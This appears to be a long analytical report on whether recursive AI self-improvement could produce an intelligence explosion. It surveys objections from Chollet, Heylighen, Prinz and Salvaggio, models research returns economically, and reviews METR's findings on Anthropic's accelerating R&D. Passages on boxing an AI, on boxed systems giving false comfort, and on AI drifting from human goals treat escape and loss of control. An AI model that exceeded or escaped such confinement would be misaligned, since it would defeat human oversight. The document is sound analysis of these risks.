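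The point about effort is weaker than it seems. The eighteenfold figure measures the rise in effort needed to double capacity, but both men define recalcitrance as the effort needed to add one unit of it. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies capacity by about three million. If the effort per doubling rose eighteenfold, the effort per unit still fell by a factor of about 165,000, and Bostrom's equation would still produce hyperbolic growth. The point about intelligence is much more serious. If intelligence rose in a straight line while hardware grew exponentially, each unit of intelligence took eighteen times as much effort at the end as at the beginning, and there would be no explosion. Thorstad's criticism therefore works only if he is right about how intelligence relates to computing power.

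He also concludes that without an explosion, people would have more time to learn about powerful systems and react to them, and anyone who still expected a catastrophe would have to explain how less powerful machines could cause one. He notes that even an attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fall far short. If the danger is distant, precautions designed now may not fit the systems that eventually arrive, just as safety measures for the rule-based programs of earlier decades might be useless for neural networks. This is a good argument against building a box too early, but it is weaker for companies that already let AI systems write most of their code, and it does not rule out confining a system that could do serious harm short of extinction.

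### Can a brain improve itself alone?

The AI researcher François Chollet made a different argument against the idea in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Florent Crivello quotes his summary in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet holds that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He thinks the environment currently limits human intelligence more than the brain does, and that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilization. On this view, a machine that improved only its own "brain" would soon be limited by the rest of the system instead.

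This view has some merit. A person born twenty thousand years ago with a brain as good as Turing's could not have designed a computer, because there was no mathematics to learn and nobody to make the parts. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with the help of aids such as technology. People have gone from stone tools to spacecraft mostly by gaining techne.

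Chollet complained that believers in an explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its holders almost supernatural control over their environment. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded, Yudkowsky called this a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's perspective. His answer is persuasive up to a point, since chimpanzees live on the same planet as we do and no change in their surroundings has turned them into engineers. But a human alone in a forest would not look especially supernatural either, so the example supports both Chollet's claim that culture matters and Yudkowsky's claim that brains do.

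Chollet based part of his case on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no method beats brute-force search on randomly chosen problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was "profoundly annoyed" by this and called the theorem trivial. His objection seems right, because the problems that matter here are not random. Someone designing a better AI system can use patterns found in past experiments, as in any other branch of engineering.

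Chollet also expected intelligence to keep growing linearly, as other sciences do, according to Mind Matters (2018). METR's task lengths already make that doubtful for AI. His denial that general intelligence exists has become harder to maintain in its strong form, now that the same kind of model can write software, work on mathematics and discuss either. But the success of language models partly supports his view, because they became capable by training on the writing of a civilization, which is where he said most human intelligence was. It also weakens his conclusion, since a machine can copy that inheritance in a way that no human brain can. His point about the environment still holds. If a better system could discover little without new experiments, and the experiments took as long as before, making it even more intelligent would not help much.

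### Heylighen and the sealed system

The cyberneticist Heylighen made a related objection to Chalmers's argument. He doubted that a mind without a rich environment could undergo an intelligence explosion, and he worried that AI would lack a body and surroundings. He also suggested that it might lack values, and that this could make its growth slow down and level off. Chalmers replied that developers could put the AI in a robot among other intelligent systems, or simulate a physical and cultural environment around it. The only reason Heylighen gave for expecting a shortage of values was that values require a rich environment, so a system that had one would not face the problem.

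If Heylighen is right, a boxed AI would be safe only because isolation had stunted it. An AI able to explode would already have the contact with the world that made its growth possible, so it would no longer be in a box. People might also draw false comfort from the boxed system, since its modest abilities would be poor evidence of what it could become once connected to anything.

Whether this follows depends on how rich an environment has to be and whether it can fit inside the box. Operators could copy a library into a computer before sealing it. A system working on AI software could write code, train a small model with it and look at the result without leaving the data centre, so a sealed environment might be enough for that kind of research. The same system could not test a new drug or build a better chip factory without outside help, so Heylighen's argument is much stronger for an explosion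 that depends on laboratories and factories. Researchers could test the argument for software by letting a system work in a closed but well-equipped environment and seeing whether its progress levels off.

### Prinz's doubts and other early objections

In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, the philosopher Jesse Prinz complained that Chalmers's argument "proves both too much and too little". He thought it proves too much because it would imply that a singularity has already happened. He used Bostrom's simulation argument, which says that if advanced beings run enough simulated worlds, most minds like ours will be inside one. If superintelligent beings created us in this way, we would be the ones confined, and Prinz suggested that they would probably destroy us before we built anything able to threaten them.

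Chalmers had some sympathy with Bostrom's argument but not with Prinz's use of it. He thought superintelligent beings would run millions of simulations at once and look only at the statistics afterwards. Unwatched simulations would pose little danger, so their creators would have no need to end ours. Prinz added that people might destroy themselves anyway through disease, environmental damage or weapons. Chalmers could accept this, because he had claimed only that superintelligence would arrive if nothing prevented it. Prinz also doubted that general intelligence was a coherent idea. This is a better objection, but it does not rule out an explosion in a narrower skill such as programming.

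Several other early objections have become less convincing. The engineer Igor Aleksander argued that designing a system more intelligent than a human would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology of thinking. Chalmers answered that machine learning might reach intelligence by a different route. Developers have since built systems that outperform most people at many intellectual tasks, and they didn't need a complete psychology to do it. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, says in Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) that some of the most aggressive guesses about AI's capabilities from ten or fifteen years ago have come true. He doesn't infer that an explosion is next, and he distrusts anyone who offers a firm timetable.

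Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant. Average IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, and culture develops too, so Hanson thought humanity would become vastly more intelligent without help from machines. Chalmers replied that this rate would add about 90 IQ points in three hundred years, far less than the difference between a human and a mouse.

### The "self" in self-improvement

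Current objections have more to do with how AI companies work. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from people writing code, to chatbots that supplied short snippets, to agents that write entire files. But the agents learned from data that people produced, and they run on computers that a company pays for. If the "self" is the model alone, it is not yet improving itself. If it also includes the staff, the data and the company, then "self-improvement" is an exaggerated term for a business using its own product.

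Salvaggio worries more specifically about judgment, and quotes *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026): "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment." In mathematics and programming, a computer can often supply the signal by checking whether an answer is right. Developers train models on such problems by having them write attempts and reinforcing the kind of text that led to correct answers. Salvaggio thinks this accounts for much of the recent progress in those fields. That progress doesn't show that the models are getting better at deciding which question to ask, which no computer can check. Zittrain argues that each new AI might also revise the definition of "better", so that after a few generations the systems could be quite different from anything people had wanted.

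The evidence on this is mixed. Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents worked on research questions from papers that people had written but not yet published. The agents handled the engineering but did not recognise when an approach had failed and they needed to start over. Anthropic gave agents an unsolved problem about whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Business Standard reports that two human researchers made modest progress in about a week, while the agents came close to solving it after more than 800 cumulative hours. People had chosen the problem, so both results are consistent with Salvaggio's view. Agents choosing good problems and abandoning bad ideas without help would be evidence against it.

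He compares a closed loop to the howl that results when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas, so without new information they may keep repeating themselves. But the comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because feedback howls when each pass amplifies the last, until the equipment can go no louder. A closed loop could likewise get worse at choosing sensible goals while becoming more capable of pursuing the ones it already had.

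Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, calls the idea that AI will start generating better and better AI by itself "nonsense" in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026). He argues that a system would also have to improve its training and hardware and test the result exhaustively in the real world. The same article describes A-Evolve-Training, a system that improved a language model over four rounds, but only modestly. Bentley is right that such experiments are a long way from an explosion. But AI companies already use AI to help with the work he lists, and he gives no reason why people must always remain essential to it.

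Salvaggio's question also matters for confining an AI. If what improves is a whole company, with its engineers, suppliers and customers, sealing off the model would probably stop much of the improvement, but it would also stop most of the business. The company would have a strong commercial reason to leave the model unconfined for as long as the people involved in improving it still seemed to be in charge.

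## Whether the self-improvement loop can sustain itself

Good expected each machine to build a better one, while Thorstad expects the remaining discoveries to become increasingly hard to make. Both effects are probably real, so the disagreement is about which is stronger. Economists already had an equation for weighing the two in other industries, and since 2025 several groups have tried to estimate its values for AI.

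### A model of AI research

Let A be software efficiency, which measures how much a given set of chips can do. If A doubles, a company can run twice as many copies of an equally good AI system on the same hardware. Let R be research effort, which for now is just the number of researchers. The growth rate of A is then

(dA/dt)/A = c · R^λ · A^(−β)

where c is a constant.

The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles A's growth rate. If λ is 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times as many researchers, because they duplicate one another's work and wait for one another's results. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, A's growth rate halves each time A doubles.

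With a fixed number of human researchers, progress therefore slows whenever β is above zero. Companies avoid this by hiring more people. The growth rate holds steady when the extra effort exactly offsets the extra difficulty, which happens when A grows λ/β times as fast as R. Researchers call this ratio r and can estimate it from history by dividing the growth rate of the software by the growth rate of research effort. Roughly, r is the number of times A doubles each time total research effort to date doubles.

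The eighteenfold rise in chip research effort that Thorstad cites is a little over four doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same period, or about five times for each doubling of effort, so r is about 5. There was no explosion because the chips were not doing the research, and effort grew only as fast as companies could pay for more of it.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Doubling A doubles the number of researchers that the hardware can run, so R is proportional to A, and the equation becomes

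(dA/dt)/A = c′ · A^(λ−β)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and growth speeds up as A rises, following the kind of hyperbola described at the start of the report. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress gradually fades.

### A worked example

Suppose that λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. These figures are an illustration and not a forecast:

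| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Fifth doubling | First ten doublings together | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 20 months | 27 years | no limit |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 5 years | no limit |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 2.7 months | 29 months | 33 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.5 months | 19.8 months | 20.5 months |

Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times as efficient. At r = 2, they would take less than two years, and the infinitely many doublings after them would happen within the following three weeks.

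In practice, these doublings wouldn't all happen. The twentieth would take about six hours, whereas training a leading model can now take three months or more. Software efficiency also has a limit, because any piece of thinking needs some minimum amount of computation and a chip can do only so much per second. Near that limit, no amount of research would produce another doubling, so r must eventually fall below 1. Nobody knows how far away the limit is.

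Even if r is below 1, software can improve very quickly for a while. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which simulates this loop on fixed hardware, treats the jump in pace when automated researchers first start work as separate from r. Suppose r is only 0.7, but a huge automated workforce cuts the first doubling of software efficiency from six months to one. Software would become 64 times as efficient in about 14 months, by which time a doubling would again take six months. At the old steady pace, the same improvement would take three years. Each doubling would take longer than the last, but people living through the first year might find it hard to tell this from an explosion.

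### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared how fast AI software improved with how fast the number of human researchers grew. In one of their examples, the computing power needed to run a leading image-recognition system fell to an eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If the number of researchers in a field takes longer than that to double, r is above 1. They judged that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown across several areas of AI and computer science. They concluded that AI systems able to do all AI research could create far better ones within months, even without new chips.

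*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, but it is not really an independent opinion because Eth and Davidson are among its 22 authors. The figures for r come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90 percent ranges of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these ranges extend below 1, so in those subfields the data are compatible with a loop that fades.

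Averaged over the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes r about 1.4. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at four and a half months, an estimate of how long software improvements currently take to double the efficiency of training. After about a year and a half, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today. This estimate is cautious in that it leaves out any initial jump from the new workforce. But it also requires software to become more than 350 times as efficient and r to stay near 1.4 throughout.

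A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually expect less than twice as fast because people get in one another's way. Researchers may be getting credit for the effects of computing power, which grew rapidly over the same years. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates of r may attribute some of these effects to better software. If so, r would be lower on fixed hardware. λ also affects the speed of an explosion. With the same r but a λ of 1, the tenfold pace would arrive after about 23 months instead of 17.

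Other errors could push r in the opposite direction. Most estimates count only improvements in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model. They leave out later training and the software that lets a model use tools. They also treat a more capable model as equivalent to more ordinary researchers. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, this assumption understates what a better model adds. Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting people who had published papers in a subfield, which misses anyone in a neighbouring field whose ideas proved useful. That could bias r either way.

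### A workforce a hundred times as large

Chan and colleagues also estimate that the automated workforce might be equivalent to between 2 million and 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies now employ. OpenAI alone can generate around ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day, and in one set of tests, AI systems used about half a million tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, and the range allows for a wide margin of error.

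They add that the current pace of efficiency improvements would multiply this workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow that much. The evidence is that the price of running a language model at a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. If software accounted for the whole decline, a hundredfold increase would take between eight months and a little over two years. Some of the decline came from better hardware, so the increase would take somewhat longer.

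Both figures depend on full automation and on expert-level systems costing no more to run than today's. A workforce a hundred times larger would speed up progress by less than a hundredfold, because the efficiency gains that created the extra workers would also have used up the easier discoveries. Progress would be about six times as fast with the average values of λ and β above, and no faster with r at 1.

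### Whether today's loop is strong enough

The estimates so far are about a future in which AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop could already sustain itself while people still do much of the work. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in the human workforce or the supply of chips.

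With full automation, a 1 percent rise in software efficiency leads to a 1 percent rise in research effort. At present it leads to a smaller rise of s percent. The loop then accelerates only if r × s is greater than 1. An r of 1.4 is enough when s is 1, but not when s is 0.5.

To estimate s, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many AI tests. They estimate that software must become about 15 percent more efficient to raise a model's score by one point. They take r to be 1 because software efficiency and the inputs to research both seem to have tripled each year. The loop therefore just sustains itself if one more point makes AI research about 15 percent more productive.

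They then compare two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made programmers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, so s is a little under 0.6 and the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

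Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Based on those answers, each point is worth only 2 to 4 percent, and the loop would have to be three and a half to seven times stronger. Naam's claim of five to ten times is not far from this. The estimates may therefore differ so much mainly because nobody knows how much AI helps researchers.

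Naam points out that AI models do better on tests than in actual work. Without human help, OpenAI's models completed only about 80 percent of the internal research tasks that would have taken a person roughly 15 minutes, although the company's models can often complete test problems that take people hours. This is a good reason to think s is still small but a weaker reason to expect it to stay small, and Naam notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

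The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues is also sensitive to r. If r were 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, and the engineers' fourfold figure were accurate, r × s would be just over 1 and the loop would already sustain itself. Spreading the gain evenly over 16 points could also hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first twelve points and doubled again over the last four, each of the last four would be worth about 19 percent, which is above the threshold. There is no evidence that this happened, but Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI has also reported that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham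 and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

One experiment suggests that the extra effort may be worth less than it seems. METR had an AI agent try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agent quickly found cheap improvements but nearly stopped progressing after a few thousand dollars of spending. People started more slowly but kept finding improvements, for roughly $2,500 per 1 percent. If AI agents generally find the easy improvements and then get stuck, running a hundred times as many would not help much. But the result comes from a single run, and a better model might get stuck later.

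Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a loop could accelerate briefly and then stall. Training a model might involve two processes that each use half of the computing power, only one of which AI can improve. Making that process ten times as efficient would make the whole job 1.8 times as efficient, and making it infinitely efficient would only double the whole job's efficiency. During the early gains, r × s might be well above 1. A company that measured it then would see what looked like the start of an explosion, but a few months later little would be left to improve.

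### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

So far, the model has treated researchers as the only thing research needs. AI researchers also need computing power, because they usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used a tenth of its research computing power in 2024 to train the models it released. The rest went to experiments and other unreleased training runs. If experiments limit progress more than a shortage of ideas does, millions of automated researchers would mostly be waiting for computing power.

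A common model of research effort gives computing power a weight of two-thirds and labour one-third. Doubling the number of researchers on fixed hardware then multiplies effort by 2^(1/3), an increase of about 26 percent. According to an automatically generated summary of Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, this cuts the effective returns to about a third of r, which puts them below 1. They would exceed 1 only if r were above 3, and only the very top of one of Ho and Whitfill's three ranges is that high. This is a serious reason to doubt an explosion, although Whitfill and Ho are also the source of the most quoted evidence for one.

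But Eth and Davidson point out that past improvements in algorithms have made both experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same chips could run more of them as A rises. Suppose a company has enough chips for 1,000 test runs a month. If training becomes twice as efficient, those chips can handle 2,000 runs of the same kind, and the bottleneck loosens as fast as the number of researchers grows.

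But this works only if the tests can stay the same size. The company will probably use its more efficient software to build more capable models, and an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. If the tests have to grow with the largest models, each will need twice as much effective computation as before, and the company will be back to 1,000 tests a month. Chan and colleagues say the limited data available suggest that a software explosion is impossible in that case. An explosion is still possible if small tests remain informative.

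Evidence is mixed on whether the self-improvement loop could sustain itself without a growing supply of chips. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at this. However, better pre-training algorithms have helped big models more than small ones, with efficiency growing by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale and 1.5 times at small scale. Some of the progress credited to software may therefore have been possible only because companies kept buying more chips. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the gap may have arisen because developers expected to have more computing power every year and so looked for methods that suit large models. If the supply stopped growing, they might look for methods that get more out of small models, as university researchers already do.

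Economists have tried to measure how well researchers and computing power can replace each other by studying how companies responded when the relative price of the two changed, but the results were inconclusive. For now, I think the limited supply of computing power is the best argument against an explosion driven by software alone, because it could keep the loop from sustaining itself even if AI did every part of a researcher's job.

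Limited hardware is a weaker argument against an intelligence explosion of any kind than against one driven by software alone, because hardware will not stay fixed. The world's supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. More capable AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips and data to help produce still more capable AI. Forethought argues that improvements in chip technology and production could drive an explosion even if the software loop is too weak alone.

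### How short each round can get

Even with plenty of chips, each round of improvement takes time. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one round the generation time. It might be decades for a new way of making chips, months for a better method of pre-training, and seconds for a change to the software around a model. Ord shows that the usual equation treats improvement as continuous, when it really comes in steps. He doesn't estimate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

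Ord proves that growth of this kind reaches infinity by a finite date only if the improvements add up without limit and the rounds shrink fast enough that their total length is finite. A minimum length for each round therefore rules this out, however much each round improves the software. The same was true of the chips that always needed three months in a factory. Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short.

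This offers little reassurance to people worried about an explosion. If each round took a week and made software 10 percent more efficient, the software would be about 140 times as efficient after a year. Ord thinks progress might first speed up as machines take over and shorten the rounds, then settle into exponential growth at a much faster rate than before, and finally level off.

The generation time also affects the estimate by Chan and colleagues. In their example, the second doubling takes less than three and a half months and the third about two and a half, so doublings would soon have to take less time than today's longest training runs. Developers can partly get around this by improving a model after its main training or by finding ways to train new ones faster. Chan and colleagues accept that nobody knows how far either method can go.

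### What would settle r

AI companies would have to supply the most useful figures, because r depends on how fast their software is improving. Published estimates for the whole process of building a model range from 3.5 to 10 times a year. If research effort triples each year, r is about 1.1 at the low end, where the loop would barely accelerate, and 2.1 at the high end, where it would transform AI within two years.

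Measuring the growth of research effort is just as difficult. Companies spend money on staff, experiments and running AI systems that help with research, and the correct growth rate is the average of the three, weighted by spending. Almost nothing is public about the AI systems. Suppose they made up 5 percent of a company's research spending and their use kept growing a hundredfold every six months, the rate OpenAI reported for internal coding. If software efficiency still only tripled each year, r would be about 0.7 instead of 1. Partly for this reason, Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide their spending.

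Better accounts would still not separate the effect of researchers from that of computing power, since both have grown together. To separate them, a company would have to run an experiment. It could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of research labour and computing power, then measure how much each team improved the efficiency of training. If teams with more researchers but no more chips made much faster progress, ideas would be the bottleneck, but if they made hardly any more progress, the bottleneck would be experiments. The company would have to continue the experiment through several doublings of efficiency to learn how quickly the work was getting harder. Cunningham and colleagues admit that this would be expensive, and suggest reducing the expense by using AI labour instead of human labour. A cheaper but much less reliable method would be to ask research managers how much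 faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

Such an experiment could establish what r is now, but not what it will be after software has become a hundred times as efficient, which the argument for an explosion depends on. Ord shows that without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, no measurement over a limited stretch can confirm or rule out an explosion, because slow growth can be followed by much faster growth. He would still count an r above 1 as evidence for an explosion, but he would also watch whether r was rising or falling. He suggests that companies might have to report how long each round of improvement takes.

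## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

AI companies hold most of the figures needed to judge whether AI is speeding up AI research. In 2026 Anthropic let an outside testing organisation, METR, examine its figures. METR studied Anthropic's research from August 12 to October 29 and published its conclusions on November 5. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI probably accounts for most of the speedup.

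### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic gave METR test scores for internal models, records of how efficient its training had become, figures for staff and computing power, and about 15 interviews with key employees. Mowshowitz quotes a longer list in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic turned down a few requests. According to The Indian Express, the data covered three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October.

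Anthropic had already estimated, in its documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, that progress was 1.7 times as fast as before. METR added these newer models and got 1.9. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who saw only public models could argue that progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines test results by item response theory, a method that examiners also use to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its usual form, the method gives each model an ability C and each test a difficulty D, and expects the model to score

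1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a describes how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the test should get half the marks. Models needn't all take the same tests, provided that enough of the tests overlap. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, puts Anthropic's version at about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Few results link those tests to Epoch's public data, so an outsider cannot easily check a score on one index against the other.

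The main result compares how fast an index rose in two periods. In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas gives the example of an index whose annual rise doubled from 15 points to 30. METR estimates that Anthropic's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the company makes about as much progress on these tests in one year as it previously made in two.

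Thomas notes that the choice of method changes the estimate even more than the interval suggests. METR therefore would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3. A figure of 1.3 would mean that Anthropic made nearly 16 months of ordinary progress in a year, which is useful to a company but hardly an explosion, while a figure of 3 would mean it made three years of progress.

Even the old rate was fast, because a straight line on this kind of index represents exponential progress. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each point on Epoch's index takes a 15 percent gain in software efficiency. If the same is true of Anthropic's points, gaining 15 points a year is equivalent to making software eight times as efficient, and gaining 28.5 points (1.9 times as many) is equivalent to making it more than fifty times as efficient.

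### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. If so, the rest of the research may have sped up by more than the headline figure. Suppose that growth in compute used to account for half of the 15 points a year and still accounts for the same 7.5. Everything else must then have gone from 7.5 points a year to 21, which is 2.8 times as fast.

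The remaining causes include AI, new staff, better data and new ideas about training, which are hard to separate because they all changed at once. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but METR stresses that this is very uncertain. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

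One such cause may be reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress and attributed it to these models. A better training method can speed up progress whether or not an AI system helped to find it. But the first reasoning models came out well before October 2025, so their arrival alone doesn't explain a change that began then.

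The 80 percent guess also helps reconcile METR's conclusions with Anthropic's. In September, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its progress that it could attribute to AI. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company made a similar judgement in its August risk report, describing research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic was less confident in that view than before because its models were nearing full marks on its most concrete tests.

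If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80 percent of the 0.9 increase, then AI added 0.72. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI raised it by a factor of about 1.6, well short of a doubling. METR and Anthropic could therefore both be right, although METR also thinks that its interviews and Anthropic's surveys are consistent with AI alone having doubled the pace. METR's evidence also includes newer models than Anthropic had in August.

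Anthropic's employees give much higher figures. In informal polls and interviews, those who used the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the figure they gave for an earlier model, Mythos 5, a few months before. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up one employee doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. In May, METR (2026) had also criticized an earlier staff survey for its small sample and coarse questions.

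People who answer a quick poll may well be thinking only of the part of their work that AI has transformed, while the slower parts still limit how fast the whole job gets done. This could help explain the gap between 12 and 1.9.

Counting code has the same problem. Anthropic reported that its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. From this figure, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, concluded that AI had more than doubled a researcher's output under every standard economic model he tried, provided the new code was as good as the old and no more long-winded (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagree, and only Claude had checked his mathematics. The assumption about quality is also doubtful, since an AI agent can produce a lot of code that a person would never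 have bothered to write.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain. For the claim to be true, the company would have to value its AI tools as much as having a staff who had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including their meetings and thinking. The author thinks a gain that large is very unlikely. The same test is useful for the twelvefold figure, because a company whose whole staff worked 12 times as fast would probably show more than a doubling on its own index.

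### What outsiders cannot check

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but the public has to take much of the reasoning on trust. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster.

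This is a reasonable excuse, since a description of what speeds up AI research is just what a rival would want. But it also means that, now and in any future assessment, the better the evidence for an acceleration, the stronger the reason to hide it.

Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. But METR writes in its own summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. The redacted evidence is therefore a poor reason to raise one's estimate above 1.9.

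There are better reasons to trust METR's judgement. It accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The estimate is more persuasive because it surprised the people who made it. But METR depended on Anthropic for nearly all its information, and its team members still disagreed with one another at the end.

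The index has weaknesses that more openness would not fix. It covers "well-specified" tasks, which a computer program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's warning that progress on messier tasks may not have accelerated as much. AI research includes plenty of well-specified tasks, such as fixing a program until it passes its tests, and plenty of messy ones, such as deciding which of ten experiments should get next month's computing power. Developers can also train models directly on tasks that a computer can grade, so one would expect to see progress on those tasks first.

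The comparison with earlier years could also mislead, because METR thinks Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a normal year would have brought 18 points instead of 15, the recent 28.5 points would be only about 1.6 times the normal pace. Other possible errors would make the estimate of 1.9 too low. Some of the company's growth rates had risen again shortly before METR finished, and the index has sometimes increased more slowly than the models' practical effects.

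### Work that AI does alone

Anthropic also tracks how much of its research Claude does with little help. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the result depends partly on how well Claude can judge its own work.

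The increase is striking, but the share of work that Claude leads is a poor measure of how much faster the company is moving. If it is a share of working time, and if work that Claude leads takes no human time, the staff can do about 35 percent more of everything else. The gain may be smaller if Claude mostly leads the easier quarter of the work. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection is uncertain because half a year of data can fit many different curves, and the last tasks handed over to AI are likely to be the ones it does worst.

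METR found that people at Anthropic were using AI mainly as an assistant. METR believed that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model without human help. But Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life" in this area, and METR expects such contributions to matter more soon.

The best public test of unaided AI research supports the cautious part of this. Salvaggio used it as evidence that AI systems lack judgement. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers from Princeton University, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave AI agents the central question of each, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The papers' authors then graded the results. This avoided two common problems,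 because the agents could not look up the answers and the graders had spent months on the same questions, unlike the overworked reviewers who usually judge conference papers.

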